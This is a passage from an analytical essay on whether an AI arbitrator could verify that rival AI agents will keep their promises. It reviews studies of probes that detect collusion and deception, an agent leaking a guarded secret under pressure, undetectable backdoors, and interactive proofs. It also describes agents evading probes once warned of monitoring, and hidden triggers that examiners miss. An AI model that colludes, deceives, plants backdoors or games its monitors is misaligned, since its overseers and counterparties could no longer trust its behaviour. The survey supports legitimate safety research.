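In a fairer test, Mohsin and Rahman gave every agent an identical prompt and let each choose whether to join the plot. A probe trained on those choices ranked an agent that joined above one that refused 73% of the time, even after the researchers removed the instruction from the text. So the activations contain some information about the decision. The probe caught 45% of attempts to collude when the researchers allowed 1% false alarms, while the best method based on reading the public discussion caught 5%. In 57% of attempts,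 no colluder argued openly for the chosen option before the vote.

Detection was far easier when the goal came from training. The researchers trained some agents to collude and didn't mention collusion in any prompt. Their probes ranked these agents above honest ones 99.5% of the time. An arbitrator might therefore find it easier to detect a lasting disposition to cheat than a one-time decision to cheat, although the probes may have picked up some other trace of the training.

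Agents may also react to being examined. Mohsin and Rahman describe an experiment in which other researchers warned colluding agents that a probe was monitoring them. The probe still ranked colluders above honest agents almost as well as before, but it caught fewer of them at a fixed threshold, which an arbitrator needs in order to issue verdicts.

### When the decision forms

If the arbitrator examines B on Thursday, B may not yet have decided what to do on Friday. In *The Point of No Return*, Merrill and Srivastava (2026) looked for the moment when a model settles on deception. They put four fairly small reasoning models in situations where deception would benefit them, such as selling a car with hidden defects, but never told them to deceive. They then cut off a model's written reasoning after a given sentence, had the model finish it 50 times, and counted the deceptive endings.

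In 16% to 58% of deceptive runs, depending on the model, the share of deceptive endings jumped by more than 30 percentage points at a single sentence. On average, the jump came 57% to 67% of the way through the reasoning. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) similarly found that agents changed their preferred action six times on average before settling on one.

An arbitrator could likewise run the simulation test several times from the exact moment of the exchange, since one run may not be typical. Merrill and Srivastava collected situations in which the same model, starting from the same point, deceived in some runs and not in others. A probability may therefore describe B better than a verdict.

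*Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (Raghav, 2026) comes closer to addressing whether an agent will keep its word. A target agent had a secret, such as an access token, and a rule from its operator never to share it. A second agent asked for the secret over up to 20 rounds. In one episode, the target refused four times, citing the rule, and then posted the secret when the other agent described the request as a routine handoff.

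A probe scored the target's activations just before each reply. On Qwen3-32B, one of the two models, it caught 82% of the replies that revealed the secret, at a threshold set to flag 5% of replies when nobody was asking for the secret. It was only modestly accurate at predicting whether a leak would come in this round or the next, and weak at predicting whether the agent would ever leak. It also flagged disclosures that were allowed.

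Most of the probe's success came from having labelled examples. A simple classifier that used only the words in the latest message ranked leaks nearly as well, scoring 0.96 against the probe's 0.98, where 0.5 is chance. A probe like this might warn of a leak at the last second, but an arbitrator has to commit itself earlier, when the probe was weakest.

### Training data and history

*AuditBench* gives some support to Leskelä's interest in an agent's origins, because the training method determined how informative a clean audit was. Suppose there is a 50% chance that B has a hidden behaviour, and that the investigator never reports one that isn't there. A clean audit lowers that chance to about 33% if B belongs to the group of models that is easiest to audit, but only to about 44% if it belongs to the hardest. An arbitrator that examined only the network, as the reader proposed, would not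 know which figure applied.

Training data can also show what B had reason to learn, for instance whether its developers rewarded it for winning negotiations regardless of how it won. Leskelä notes that an agent's history might help others verify that it values keeping its word, but she expects that inferring an agent's behaviour from its training data would be laborious.

Even an arbitrator with complete knowledge of a model's training may not be able to tell what the model believes. Cooney and colleagues note that a model trained to say the sky is green might be lying, might have come to believe it, or might have learned the words as a reflex. They surveyed seven families of models that researchers had trained to deceive or keep secrets. Those researchers knew exactly what they had trained the models on, but the survey found limited evidence that most of the models held the beliefs they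 were supposed to be lying about.

History would be most informative if B's owner built an agent only for this deal and trained it where A or the arbitrator could watch. Leskelä mentions this option when discussing delegates, agents that bargain for someone else. Such a delegate would have a short history and few chances to acquire other aims. But she questions whether a single deal can be separated from the work of carrying it out, which may require a more general and less transparent agent.

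### The agent's surroundings

B's conduct depends partly on things outside B, and Raghav's experiment shows how strong that dependence can be. Qwen3-32B leaked the secret in 66 of 152 episodes when the second agent pressed for it, in none of 53 when the second agent never asked, and in none of 25 when the model worked alone. The model and the rule were the same throughout. An arbitrator that examined the model in isolation would have seen it keep the rule every time. To predict what B will do in Friday's exchange, the arbitrator has to know who can send B messages before then and what those senders are trying to achieve.

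The arbitrator also needs to know what B controls. Tang and colleagues draw on a tradition in the theory of software agents that distinguishes what an agent can commit itself to from what it can commit others to. If ten copies of B have access to the research results, a promise by one copy gives little assurance about the other nine unless it covers them and B can enforce it.

B might let the arbitrator examine only the part of itself that handles the exchange. Leskelä doubts that this would be enough, because the rest of B could use a trustworthy part deceptively. Suppose one module of B faithfully sends whatever is in a certain folder. The arbitrator could examine that module thoroughly and find nothing wrong, while another part of B filled the folder with padding.

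An agent that redesigned itself to be easy to interpret could still have arranged a betrayal beforehand, and Leskelä expects that ruling this out would take a lot of resources. If an agent B gives the arbitrator a list of its tools, copies and programs, the arbitrator can check everything on the list but can't learn from it what B left off. Records kept by the company that hosts B would be better evidence, provided B can't alter them.

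### From hidden goals to particular promises

Finding a goal that someone trained into a model is a different task from predicting whether an agent will keep a particular promise. An audit might reveal that B wants its owner to stay ahead of A, but B could still send its real results because it wants A's in return or because it keeps its word. An agent with no hidden goal could break its promise under pressure, or because it changed its mind halfway through its reasoning. A trained-in goal also tends to show itself on many occasions, which gives an auditor many chances to notice it, while the promise about Friday comes due only once.

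Researchers have so far studied promises and detection separately. Shi and colleagues compared what models planned, announced and did in repeated games, but no examiner tried to predict the outcome. In their one-shot study, the researchers assigned the announcements, so the models broke promises they had not chosen to make. Raghav predicted breaches of an operator's rule, and Mohsin and Rahman predicted decisions to collude. None of these experiments tested an examiner's predictions of whether an agent would keep a promise it had chosen to make.

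The detection results can still give a rough idea of what an arbitrator might achieve if similar results held for promises. The table below treats each flagged agent as rejected and, like the earlier examples, assumes that 30% of agents are sincere.

| What the probe had to detect | Sincere agents accepted | False acceptance rate | Accepted agents that are sincere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of a hidden goal, relevant persona active | 98% | 6% | 88% |
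| Denial of a hidden goal, relevant persona inactive | 98% | 98% | 30% |
| A leak, just before it happens | 95% | 18% | 69% |
| A free decision to collude | 99% | 55% | 44% |

The file exchange requires at least 50%, so the collusion probe would not be good enough even for that. A deal in which an agent would lose nine times as much from betrayal as it stands to gain requires 90%, which none of the probes would reach. The figure for leaks is probably too favourable, because the 5% of false alarms came from episodes in which nobody was pressing the agent. That 5% is also the rate for a single reply, so an honest agent that makes 20 replies has about a 64% chance of triggering at least one false alarm, if false alarms are independent. Nobody had trained the models in these experiments to evade the probes, but an agent with a valuable deal at stake would have good reason to learn how.

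## Could it understand agents as complex as itself?

The arbitrator might not be able to understand B's weights even if it had all of them. Leskelä asks how much more intelligent than its subjects the arbitrator would have to be, and thinks that very complex networks could stay inscrutable even to far more competent agents. She notes that no human could predict a salamander's next action from a snapshot of its brain, let alone its motives an hour later. Researchers have spent years trying to emulate the worm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons, mostly without success.

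A reader of her post doubted that the worm fits the argument. As far as the reader knew, biologists have mapped the worm's connections but not their strengths, which correspond to the weights of an artificial network. Without the strengths, nobody can run the worm's brain on a computer. The arbitrator could run B, though, if B's owner handed over its weights.

The objection seems right about the worm, but the arbitrator could run a network without understanding it. Researchers can run open-weight language models as often as they like, and their audits still miss hidden behaviour. If the arbitrator knew every message that B would receive before noon on Friday, it could run B on those messages and see what it sends. Because it doesn't know them, it has to either test B on many possible sets of messages or find something in the network that shows whether B would keep its commitment whatever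 messages it received.

### What more computing power can do

Simulating one exchange takes about as much computation as B uses in a real one. To finish 300 simulated exchanges in the time of one real exchange, the arbitrator would need about 300 times B's computing power. With the same power as B, it would take about 300 times as long. Leskelä pictures the arbitrator as a system with vastly more computing power than its subjects. That would be enough for this kind of testing, and the arbitrator would not need to be more intelligent than its subjects. But the extra power only provides more samples, and B may still recognise the tests.

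Finding something that holds for every possible Friday is harder, and if someone has deliberately hidden B's behaviour, extra computing power may barely help. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, studied classifiers trained by an untrusted company. Their example is a bank that buys a model for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key, and anyone with the key can make a slight change to any application so that the model approves it. This hidden mechanism is a *backdoor*. They proved that a backdoor can be undetectable to anyone who lacks the key and has realistic computing power, in these settings:

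| What the examiner can see | Models covered | What the examiner cannot do | Cryptographic assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Any classifier | Find one input on which the original and altered models differ | Digital signatures are secure |
| The whole model and its training data | Random Fourier feature models, which learn only how to weight a fixed set of random functions | Tell an altered model from a clean one | Certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points) are hard |
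| The whole model and its training data | Networks with one hidden layer of random units | Tell an altered model from a clean one | Finding a certain hidden pattern in random data is hard |

Cryptography makes the searcher's work grow much faster than the hider's. If trying every key is the only way to find a secret, each extra bit in the key doubles the search. An arbitrator with a million times more computing power than a rival examiner could therefore search for a key only about 20 bits longer. Leskelä calls the difficulty of obfuscating intentions, compared with that of detecting the obfuscation, a fundamental question, and in these cases obfuscating is much easier.

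The results for examiners who can see the whole model cover only simple models, so they don't prove that an arbitrator with B's weights would miss a backdoor in a large language model. They do rule out a general guarantee that a sufficiently clever examiner can find whatever a network contains. To use a backdoor against A, somebody with the key has to get a message to B before the exchange, so the arbitrator could insist on controlling what B reads that day. But an agent that prefers to send padding needs no key, and the theorems don't establish whether an examiner could detect that preference.

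### Defences that don't have to find the backdoor

In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) show that one can sometimes remove a backdoor without detecting it. They compare this to washing one's hands, which removes invisible germs and does no harm if there are none.

Their introductory example is a program that adds and subtracts numbers modulo n (keeping only the remainder after division by n) but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To add x and y safely, the user picks a random number u, has the program compute x + u and y − u, and then has it add the two results. With n = 10, x = 3, y = 4 and u = 5, the program returns 8 and 9, whose sum modulo 10 is 7, the correct answer. If the three calls fail independently, all three are correct about 61% of the time. That is less reliable than a single direct call, but the user can repeat the process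 with a new u each time and take a majority vote. With 101 repetitions, the vote is wrong only about 1% of the time. An error planted at one particular sum no longer matters much, because the user almost never gives the program that sum directly.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove similar results for models whose correct answers are close to a linear function, a polynomial, or a function from a class that includes shallow decision trees. They assume nothing about the suspect model that the defender can't check. But the method needs a known mathematical relation between the correct answers to different questions, and nobody knows one for "Will B send its real results?" Cleaning B would also go beyond the arbitrator's job of reporting on it, and A would then have to deal with the cleaned version.

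Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) ask in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* which kinds of function a defender can protect. In their game, an attacker chooses a function and then learns a randomly chosen trigger. The attacker alters the function so that its output changes on the trigger but on almost no other input. The defender receives either the original function with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, and has to tell which.

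A defender with unlimited computing power can win reliably if the share of altered inputs is small enough for the complexity of the class of functions. The relevant measure of complexity is the class's VC dimension, the largest number of inputs to which its functions can assign every combination of yes-or-no outputs. If the dimension is 1,000, the altered share has to be well below one in 1,000. The defender learns a fresh copy of the function from a small sample of its outputs, which probably includes no altered ones, and checks whether the copy agrees with the function on the suspicious input. Repeating this and taking a vote makes the check more reliable. The same method works in a reasonable time for any class that a computer can learn efficiently.

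Christiano and colleagues prove, under cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient defender does noticeably better than guessing on the much broader class of all circuits of moderate size. Their proof relies on obfuscation, which scrambles a program so that nobody can tell which of two programs with the same behaviour it came from.

Decision trees are much easier to defend. A tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to an input before giving an answer, and a random input has only about a one-in-a-million chance of reaching a given answer 20 tests deep. An alteration that affects very few inputs must involve a deep branch, in either the original tree or the altered one, so the defender only has to follow the suspicious input through the tree and reject it if it goes unusually deep. Christiano and colleagues call defences of this kind mechanistic, because they rely on how the function arrived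 at its answer.

They studied backdoors because of deceptive alignment, the possibility that an AI system behaves well only while it detects signs that it is in training. They think ordinary training is unlikely to produce cryptographic obfuscation but could plausibly produce a network that is obscure in a looser sense. They also suggest that access to the whole training process might reveal the trigger anyway, since the case they constructed to be impossible would be easy for a defender who knew the key used to build it. This is another reason for the arbitrator to ask for B's history, and to be especially suspicious of networks that B itself has edited.

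Their defender has an advantage over the arbitrator because it judges a single input when the function receives it. An arbitrator that reports on Thursday has to rule out triggers in messages sent later.

The newer *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) covers backdoors that an attacker installs only through the labels of training examples. It points out that a training procedure which teaches a model the rule for recognising a trigger is itself a method for learning that rule. A defender with the model's weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same procedure and reconstruct the rule. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker can't install it this way either. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the attacker's and defender's success rose together when the rule was easy, and both stayed at chance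 when it was cryptographically hard.

Kaneko's theorem does not cover the backdoors of Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, or any that someone writes directly into the weights. It also assumes that the defender already has examples of the trigger. The arbitrator may have no examples if B's trigger is for a single betrayal that has not happened yet.

### Making the agent prove its claim

If B is sincere, it wants the arbitrator to believe it, so the arbitrator can ask B for a proof instead of searching B for evidence of betrayal. If B can't supply one, the arbitrator can reject B without finding out what, if anything, it was hiding, so a well-hidden backdoor would be of little use to B.

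Since the 1980s, computer scientists have studied *interactive proofs*, in which a powerful prover makes a claim and a weak verifier asks questions that would expose a false one. *Verifiable Computation with Massively Parallel Interactive Proofs* (2012) describes the goal as checking an answer "using resources considerably smaller than those required to solve the problem".

Suppose B claims that two large diagrams of points and lines are really different, meaning that no relabelling of the points turns one into the other. The arbitrator can't work this out itself. It can still test B's claim:

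1. The arbitrator secretly picks one of the diagrams at random.
2. It shuffles the labels on the points and shows B the result.
3. B says which diagram the shuffled one came from.
4. The arbitrator rejects the claim if B is wrong, and otherwise repeats the test.

If the diagrams differ, B can use its greater power to answer correctly every time. If they are the same, the shuffled diagram could have come from either, so B can only guess, however powerful it is. It would then pass one round half the time and 20 rounds about once in a million attempts. The arbitrator only has to pick a diagram, shuffle it and compare B's answer with its pick. The test works even if B knows the whole procedure in advance, as long as B can't see or predict the pick.

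Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, give the two conditions that a proof system has to meet:

- *Completeness*: if the claim is true, the honest prover convinces the verifier with probability at least 1 − ε_c.
- *Soundness*: if the claim is false, every possible prover fails to convince the verifier with probability at least 1 − ε_s.

The two error rates, ε_c and ε_s, must add up to less than 1. An arbitrator that tested the claim "I will keep this contract" in this way would accept at least a share 1 − ε_c of sincere agents, and its false acceptance rate would be at most ε_s. Soundness covers every possible prover, so the limit on false acceptances would hold even against an agent that had studied the arbitrator for years. Eight rounds with the same odds as the diagram test would reduce the false acceptance rate to 0.39%. If 30% of applicants were sincere, that would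 be low enough even for the deal in which the loss from a betrayal is 99 times the gain.

In an interactive proof, the verifier can be much weaker than the prover. If the prover has enough computing power, the verifier can check the answer to any problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long the solution takes. The verifier can check even more problems with two provers that can't communicate during the test, because it can check their answers against each other. An arbitrator might do this with two copies of B. For claims that fit this framework, the arbitrator could be less capable than the agents it examines, which would also remove much of the cost that worries Leskelä.

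### Models trained to prove their answers

In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) trained a model to prove its own answers to a verifier. The task was to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers, the largest number that divides both. To prove that 6 is the greatest common divisor of 84 and 30, a prover can show that 6 divides both and that 3 × 30 − 84 = 6. The equation means that any number that divides both 84 and 30 must also divide 6, so none can be larger than 6. The verifier needs only a few steps of arithmetic to check this.

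According to a summary by Papernotes, a site that reviews research papers, the best training method produced a model that proved its answer correct 96% of the time. When it failed, a user would get an answer without a valid proof. Amit and colleagues stress that no model, however it was trained, can convince the verifier of a wrong answer on any input, except with a small probability. This guarantee is stronger than high average accuracy, but somebody must first design a verifier for the task.

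Hammond and Adam-Day tried to do without one by having the verifier learn which questions to ask. In their main experiment, GPT-4o was the prover and the weaker GPT-4o-mini was the verifier, which had to decide whether a Python program met a description in ordinary language. Some programs contained a subtle bug, typically a change of about seven characters. With the best methods, talking to the prover improved the verifier's accuracy by around 11% over a verifier trained alone.

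Part of that gain may reflect a poor baseline. The verifier trained alone had learned to reject too many programs. A change to the training raised its accuracy considerably but made little difference to the verifiers that had a prover. But it improved every method's results on the programs that verifiers most consistently misjudged, and those results matter more to an arbitrator than the average.

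A learned verifier also lacks the guarantee that makes interactive proofs attractive. Hammond and Adam-Day prove that a perfect solution to their training game would be a valid proof system, but ordinary training may not find that solution. They warn against treating the current method as a guarantee of safety. Their training also rewards the prover for misleading the verifier, so training an arbitrator this way would also produce a prover skilled at deception.

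### Why a promise is hard to prove

Some claims about an agent already fit the framework. B could prove that a given network produced a given output from a given input, because this is a claim about one finite computation. Its owner might also prove that the network was trained by an agreed procedure. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues suggest this as a remedy for backdoors, as long as the proof also covers the random numbers used in training. They note that producing such a proof takes much more work than the training itself. The remedy also suits a company that only supplies computing power better than one that supplies expertise, because the customer has to specify the training procedure in advance.

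A proof can also cover a small component on all its possible inputs. *Attention at Absolute Zero* (2026) reports on small blocks that researchers trained on top of language models to answer yes-or-no questions by following chains of statements. Each of the 23 blocks that learned the task has a proof that it never answers yes when the correct answer is no, for chains of any length. The proof method also rejected a block that had been right on all 3,000 random tests. Those tests let the block run until it settled, but in normal use its answer is read earlier, and at that point it was wrong on chains of four or more statements. The proofs do not cover how accurately the language model passes the statements to the block, which the researchers could only measure.

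For B to prove that it will keep a promise, someone first has to define keeping it in mathematical terms. That might be possible for "B will send the file with this digital fingerprint at noon", but whether the file contains real results is a judgment about research. B then has to prove that it will keep the promise whatever messages it receives beforehand. If B reads just 100 words or word fragments from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 10^470 possible messages. That is too many to check one by one, so the proof would have to exploit some regularity in B's structure.

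In principle, an interactive proof could cover all those messages at once, if B is a fixed program and the contract is mathematically precise. But the theory allows the prover unlimited computing power, which B doesn't have. Even a sincere B might be unable to find the proof, because it doesn't know what it would do in all those cases either. An arbitrator that accepted only proven promises would currently reject nearly every agent, sincere or not.

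The proof would also cover only the network and inputs in the mathematical description. B could keep its proven promise while another copy of B sabotages the results. *Model checkers*, programs that check whether a formally described system obeys a formal rule, share this limitation. *iSMC* (2026) adds interactive certification to a model checker, so a user can verify the checker's conclusion without trusting the checker. But the user still has to trust that the description matches the real system.

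### Agents built to be examined

If agents like B are too messy to prove much about, they might rebuild themselves in a form that is easier to check, and the prospect of more trade would give them a reason to do so. Leskelä thinks superhuman systems may come to understand the foundations of intelligence better than human researchers do, and could then replace their tangled designs with compact ones.

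Two designs that behave identically can differ in how easily an examiner can find a hidden exception. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a logical formula that contains one. In one version, no part of the formula does anything unusual when the exception occurs, so an examiner who looks for rare events finds none. In an equivalent version, one part switches on for the exception and almost never otherwise. An arbitrator could require agents to submit their designs in a form like the second, if researchers knew of such a form for a capable agent.

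Leskelä mentions an argument from interpretability research that many different models can do equally well on the same task, so some of them are probably understandable. She doubts that this extends to general intelligence, especially when agents compete and need to use computing power efficiently. An agent that gave up some capability to become transparent would fall behind opaque rivals unless partners rewarded the change. To recover a loss equivalent to 50 units from the redesign, B would need more than 50 file exchanges that A would otherwise have refused. She also points out that a compact design isn't necessarily readable, and that interpreting an agent's decisions may not let anyone verify what it will do in a particular negotiation.

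A less drastic redesign would divide the agent into modules, each small enough to examine separately and perhaps with a history that the arbitrator could trace. Leskelä is sceptical of this too, because in a complex world the parts of an effective agent's reasoning may depend heavily on one another. She notes that the human brain is probably quite modular and is still hard to read. The proven blocks in *Attention at Absolute Zero* have the same problem on a small scale, because each is reliable only if the rest of the model gives it the right inputs.

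Leskelä reasons that if agents redesigned themselves for transparency, early systems would be poor at making credible commitments despite their other abilities, but their successors could eventually make strong ones by examining each other directly. In that case, agents might need an arbitrator mainly in the early period, when they would also be hardest to examine.

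## Why would rivals trust the arbitrator with their secrets and its verdicts?

To examine B thoroughly, the arbitrator may need B's weights, its records and a list of everything it controls. These are worth far more to B than one exchange of files. Suppose B would lose 100 units if A obtained its weights, and would gain 1 unit from an honest deal. Then even a sincere B should refuse any examination with more than a 1% chance of leaking the weights to A. A has the same worry about its own weights, and it must also rely on a verdict about B that it can't check itself. How serious these worries are depends on who builds the arbitrator and what the builder or operator could gain by abusing it.

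### Who would build it

Leskelä lists three ways an arbitrator could be created. In one, people in AI laboratories or safety organisations could set it up because they expect cooperative commitments to bring long-term benefits. She thinks some useful policy work may already be possible, and that leading laboratories could coordinate such projects. An arbitrator built early would predate the powerful agents it has to judge, so none of them could have biased its original design. But the laboratories would own the agents, and each would want its own to pass verification. The arbitrator would also need upgrades as the agents improved, and by then the agents might be making those upgrades themselves.

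On the second route, AI systems build the arbitrator jointly and monitor one another. Leskelä expects that if several agents of similar ability take part, they can be fairly confident that none of them has secretly biased the result. This is plausible for the parts that the builders can read, such as the training code. It is less plausible for the trained network, because the builders can't read even one another's networks, and the arbitrator has to be far more capable than they are. As the previous section described, whoever trains a model can sometimes hide a backdoor that nobody else can detect, at least in simple models.

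To avoid depending on one trainer, the builders could agree on a training recipe, combine random numbers from all of them, and each train the network separately. If the networks matched exactly, either no builder had altered its training or all of them had made the same change. A builder could still have hidden something in the shared training data. The method would also be expensive, since five builders would pay for the same training five times.

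They could instead build one arbitrator each and take a majority vote. Suppose there are five arbitrators with independent errors, and each accepts 90% of sincere agents and 20% of insincere ones. The majority then accepts 99% of sincere agents and 6% of insincere ones. If some builders rig their arbitrators to accept a particular insincere agent, its chance of winning the majority vote rises as follows.

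| Rigged arbitrators, out of five | Chance that the insincere agent passes |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6% |
| 1 | 18% |
| 2 | 49% |
| 3 | 100% |

So one dishonest builder can't decide the outcome, but it can triple the chances of an agent it favors, and two can raise them to nearly 50%. Leskelä's claim covers only an agent acting alone. The figures are also optimistic, because a trick that fools one arbitrator will often fool another of similar design. And joint construction gives no assurance to an agent that took no part in it, since all five builders might want that agent rejected.

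The third route is for an agent with other goals to offer the service in return for security and resources. Leskelä thinks that some agents may happen to be more credible than average, at least to some others, and may try to profit from this. Such an arbitrator would learn its customers' plans before they acted. *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (Sun, Stephenson and colleagues, 2023) describes how people already exploit a similar position on blockchains. Whoever decides the order of transactions can see other people's trades, simulate the results, and insert a trade of their own just before or after to make a profit. An arbitrator that also ran a research programme could use B's results in the same way.

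### Would it become a single dominant power?

A reader of Leskelä's post asked whether her proposal amounts to creating a singleton, a single agency with final power over everyone else. An arbitrator that can only issue verdicts isn't a singleton, but its capability could allow it to become one (see the first section). It might also hold copies of every agent's weights, and if it acquired a private aim, it could influence who trades with whom by giving false verdicts in a few well-chosen cases.

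The builders might prevent this by dividing the arbitrator's hardware among themselves so that it can't run without all of them. Any builder could then shut it down, but could also hold up everyone else's deals by threatening to. The arrangement works only as long as the arbitrator can't get computing power elsewhere. That is harder to ensure with Leskelä's version, which keeps growing by collecting resources from its customers, so the builders would have to control how it used those resources as well as how it reached its verdicts.

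### A mediator who only wants peace

Leskelä's arbitrator, which has no goals beyond its task, would resemble the neutral mediator that many diplomats and scholars recommend. But Kydd (2003) argues in *Which Side Are You On?* that neutrality can make a mediator useless when its job is to supply information.

Kydd takes his examples from two wars. In 1982, after Argentina had seized the Falkland Islands, the American Secretary of State Alexander Haig sent an envoy to warn its leader, General Galtieri, that Britain would fight. The warning was true, but Galtieri didn't believe it. In 1999 the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin went to Belgrade while NATO was preparing to invade, and Russian officials warned the Serbian leader Slobodan Milošević to take the threat seriously. Milošević accepted NATO's terms. Kydd argues that Haig sympathised with Britain and would have issued the warning whether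 or not it was true, while Russia was on Serbia's side and had no reason to exaggerate. He acknowledges a rival account in which Russia was no longer aligned with Milošević and the invasion threat was unimportant.

In his model, country 1 holds most of something that country 2 wants, and can offer it a larger share to avoid a war. A mediator has some information about whether country 2 would rather fight than accept the present division, and gives country 1 a message. With the values Kydd uses in his illustrations, country 1 holds 60% of the prize, would win a war 40% of the time, and would lose 0.3 from fighting. The mediator's information is right 60% of the time. If country 1 believes the mediator, the formulas give these risks of war:

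| The mediator's information | It tells country 1 that country 2 is unwilling to fight | It tells country 1 that country 2 is willing to fight |
|---|---|---|
| Country 2 is unwilling to fight | 20% | 3% |
| Country 2 is willing to fight | 30% | 5% |

The warning makes country 1 offer 58% of the prize instead of 50%, so it reduces the risk of war in both rows. A mediator who cares only about peace would therefore always give the warning, and country 1, knowing this, would ignore it. Country 1 will believe the mediator only if the mediator wants country 1 to keep a large share. In this example, if a war would also lower the mediator's payoff by 0.3, the mediator has to value that share about 0.8 to 1.4 times as much as country 1 does.

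An arbitrator that wanted as many agreements as possible would have a similar motive to call every agent sincere. A later model, in Kydd's *When Can Mediators Build Trust?* (2006), is closer to this case because its mediator tries to build trust between two parties. Kydd finds that a mediator that cares only about cooperation, with no intrinsic commitment to honesty, is ineffective in a single round. A mediator's desire to keep a reputation for honesty can make up for a limited amount of bias or indifference.

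However, both models concern mediators with goals, even if the only goal is peace. Kydd distinguishes such mediators from the one in some mathematical theories, which he calls "an automaton, not an actor with preferences and beliefs". Leskelä's arbitrator is supposed to be close to an automaton, so Kydd's argument doesn't refute her proposal. It does identify a goal that the builders must avoid giving the arbitrator. If they rewarded it during training for every completed deal, they could create the mediator that Kydd describes.

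Rewarding accuracy would be better, but real deals can reveal only the mistake of accepting an agent that cheats. A rejected agent never gets the chance to show that it would have been honest, so an arbitrator trained only on real deals could avoid nearly all visible mistakes by rejecting almost every agent. The builders would also need to train it on agents whose intentions they already knew.

### When somebody can check the verdict

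Kydd assumes that the listener can't check the message. If the arbitrator supplied a proof with its verdict, A could check the proof without relying on the arbitrator's motives, just as it can confirm that 6 divides 84 no matter who claims it. When no proof is available, the risk of exposure may still keep the arbitrator honest. Crescenzi, Kadera and colleagues build on Kydd's model in *A Supply Side Theory of Mediation* and argue that mediators from democracies lose more by deceiving, because the media there are more likely to find out.

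Corruption is harder to detect when the arbitrator also makes honest mistakes. In the earlier example, about 34% of the agents that the arbitrator accepts go on to defect. If it started selling verdicts and that share rose to 36%, A would need the results of more than 2,000 deals to be reasonably sure that anything had changed. Even then, the cause might be that agents had become better at deceiving. Near-perfect accuracy would make the verdicts more useful and corruption much easier to detect.

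### What a profit-seeking arbitrator would reveal

An honest arbitrator may still reveal very little. Lizzeri (1999), in *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries*, studied certifiers that learn the quality of what sellers offer and choose how much to tell buyers. In a class of markets, a monopoly certifier does best by revealing only whether quality exceeds a minimal standard, and it can still take a large share of the gains.

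The five agents from the section on preferences, whose reliability ranges from 10% to 90%, show how this can happen. Without an arbitrator, partners treat each agent as 50% reliable, so each gets 0.50 units. An arbitrator then charges 0.39 units for a certificate stating only that its holder is at least 10% reliable, and partners assume that any agent without one is the least reliable of the five. An agent gets 0.50 − 0.39 = 0.11 units if it pays and 0.10 if it refuses. All five therefore pay, and the arbitrator collects 1.95 units while partners learn nothing new.

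If an arbitrator discloses too little, a competitor could attract the best agents by offering them a full report, and Lizzeri shows that competition can lead certifiers to reveal everything. But an arbitrator that needs more computing power than any agent may be too expensive to duplicate. Competing arbitrators might also attract applicants by being lenient. If agent A will rely on a verdict about agent B, A should therefore have a say in which arbitrator examines B, particularly if B pays the fee.

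The example treats the agents' reliability as fixed, but the hope is that verification will make more of them sincere. Albano and Lizzeri (2001), in *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality*, let the seller choose the quality of its goods. A certifier gives the seller more reason to provide high quality, but quality remains lower than it would be if buyers were fully informed. A profit-seeking arbitrator might similarly make sincerity more rewarding, though less so than an arbitrator that fully revealed each agent's reliability.

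Brief verdicts can also have an innocent explanation. *Coarse Grades*, a study of quality labels, notes that pass/fail certifiers such as Underwriters Laboratories typically keep the exact test results confidential. An arbitrator that published its reasons for accepting B might reveal B's secrets. A one-word verdict protects those secrets, but A can't tell from it whether the arbitrator examined B carefully.

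### Bribing the arbitrator

Economists call it *capture* when the parties that a certifier examines gain control over its findings. Suppose the arbitrator makes a profit of 10 units a month, and values each month's profit at 99% of the previous month's. Its future business is then worth 990 units. If taking a bribe carries a 5% chance of exposure, and exposure would end the business, a bribe has to exceed 49.5 units to be worth taking. No agent would pay that much to cheat in the file exchange, where fooling a sincere partner brings only 2 units more than having no deal, but an agent that stood to gain 100 units from a betrayal would.

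So the arbitrator could judge thousands of small deals honestly and still take bribes in the few that matter most. Its clean record would be as misleading as that of an agent that keeps its commitments only until the stakes are higher. Low fees make bribery easier. If customers bargained the arbitrator's profit down to 1 unit a month, a bribe of 5 units would be enough to corrupt it. Earlier sections gave reasons to want cheap examinations, but fees also need to leave the arbitrator enough profit that it won't risk losing its business for a bribe.

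The chance of exposure matters just as much. Some methods for getting AI agents to cooperate require each agent to know the others' private parameters. Sun and colleagues expect agents to prefer showing these to a mediator that vouches for them, and they expect that the mediator can then take bribes to misreport them. The mediator runs no risk because no single agent can provide evidence of the cheating, and in the calculation above, a 0% chance of exposure makes any bribe worth taking.

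An arbitrator that accepts everybody, like the one that charged 0.39, attracts no bribes because every agent gets a favourable verdict without one. A lack of bribes is therefore poor evidence that an arbitrator's verdicts are useful.

### Inspections that reveal too much

Even if the verdicts were honest, B might refuse to be examined because of what else the examination would reveal. States face the same problem when they negotiate limits on weapons. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that monitoring must reveal enough that cheating isn't worthwhile, but not so much that the monitoring side would rather exploit the information than keep the deal. If no level of monitoring meets both requirements, the two sides keep arming even though both would prefer an agreement.

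Iraq is their starkest case. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, yet it kept obstructing inspectors. The office that had hidden the programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, who lived in the palaces large enough to hide weapons work. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. American officials took Iraq's resistance as a sign that it still had something to hide, which contributed to the invasion of 2003. A sincere agent that refused an examination to protect its weights could be similarly misunderstood.

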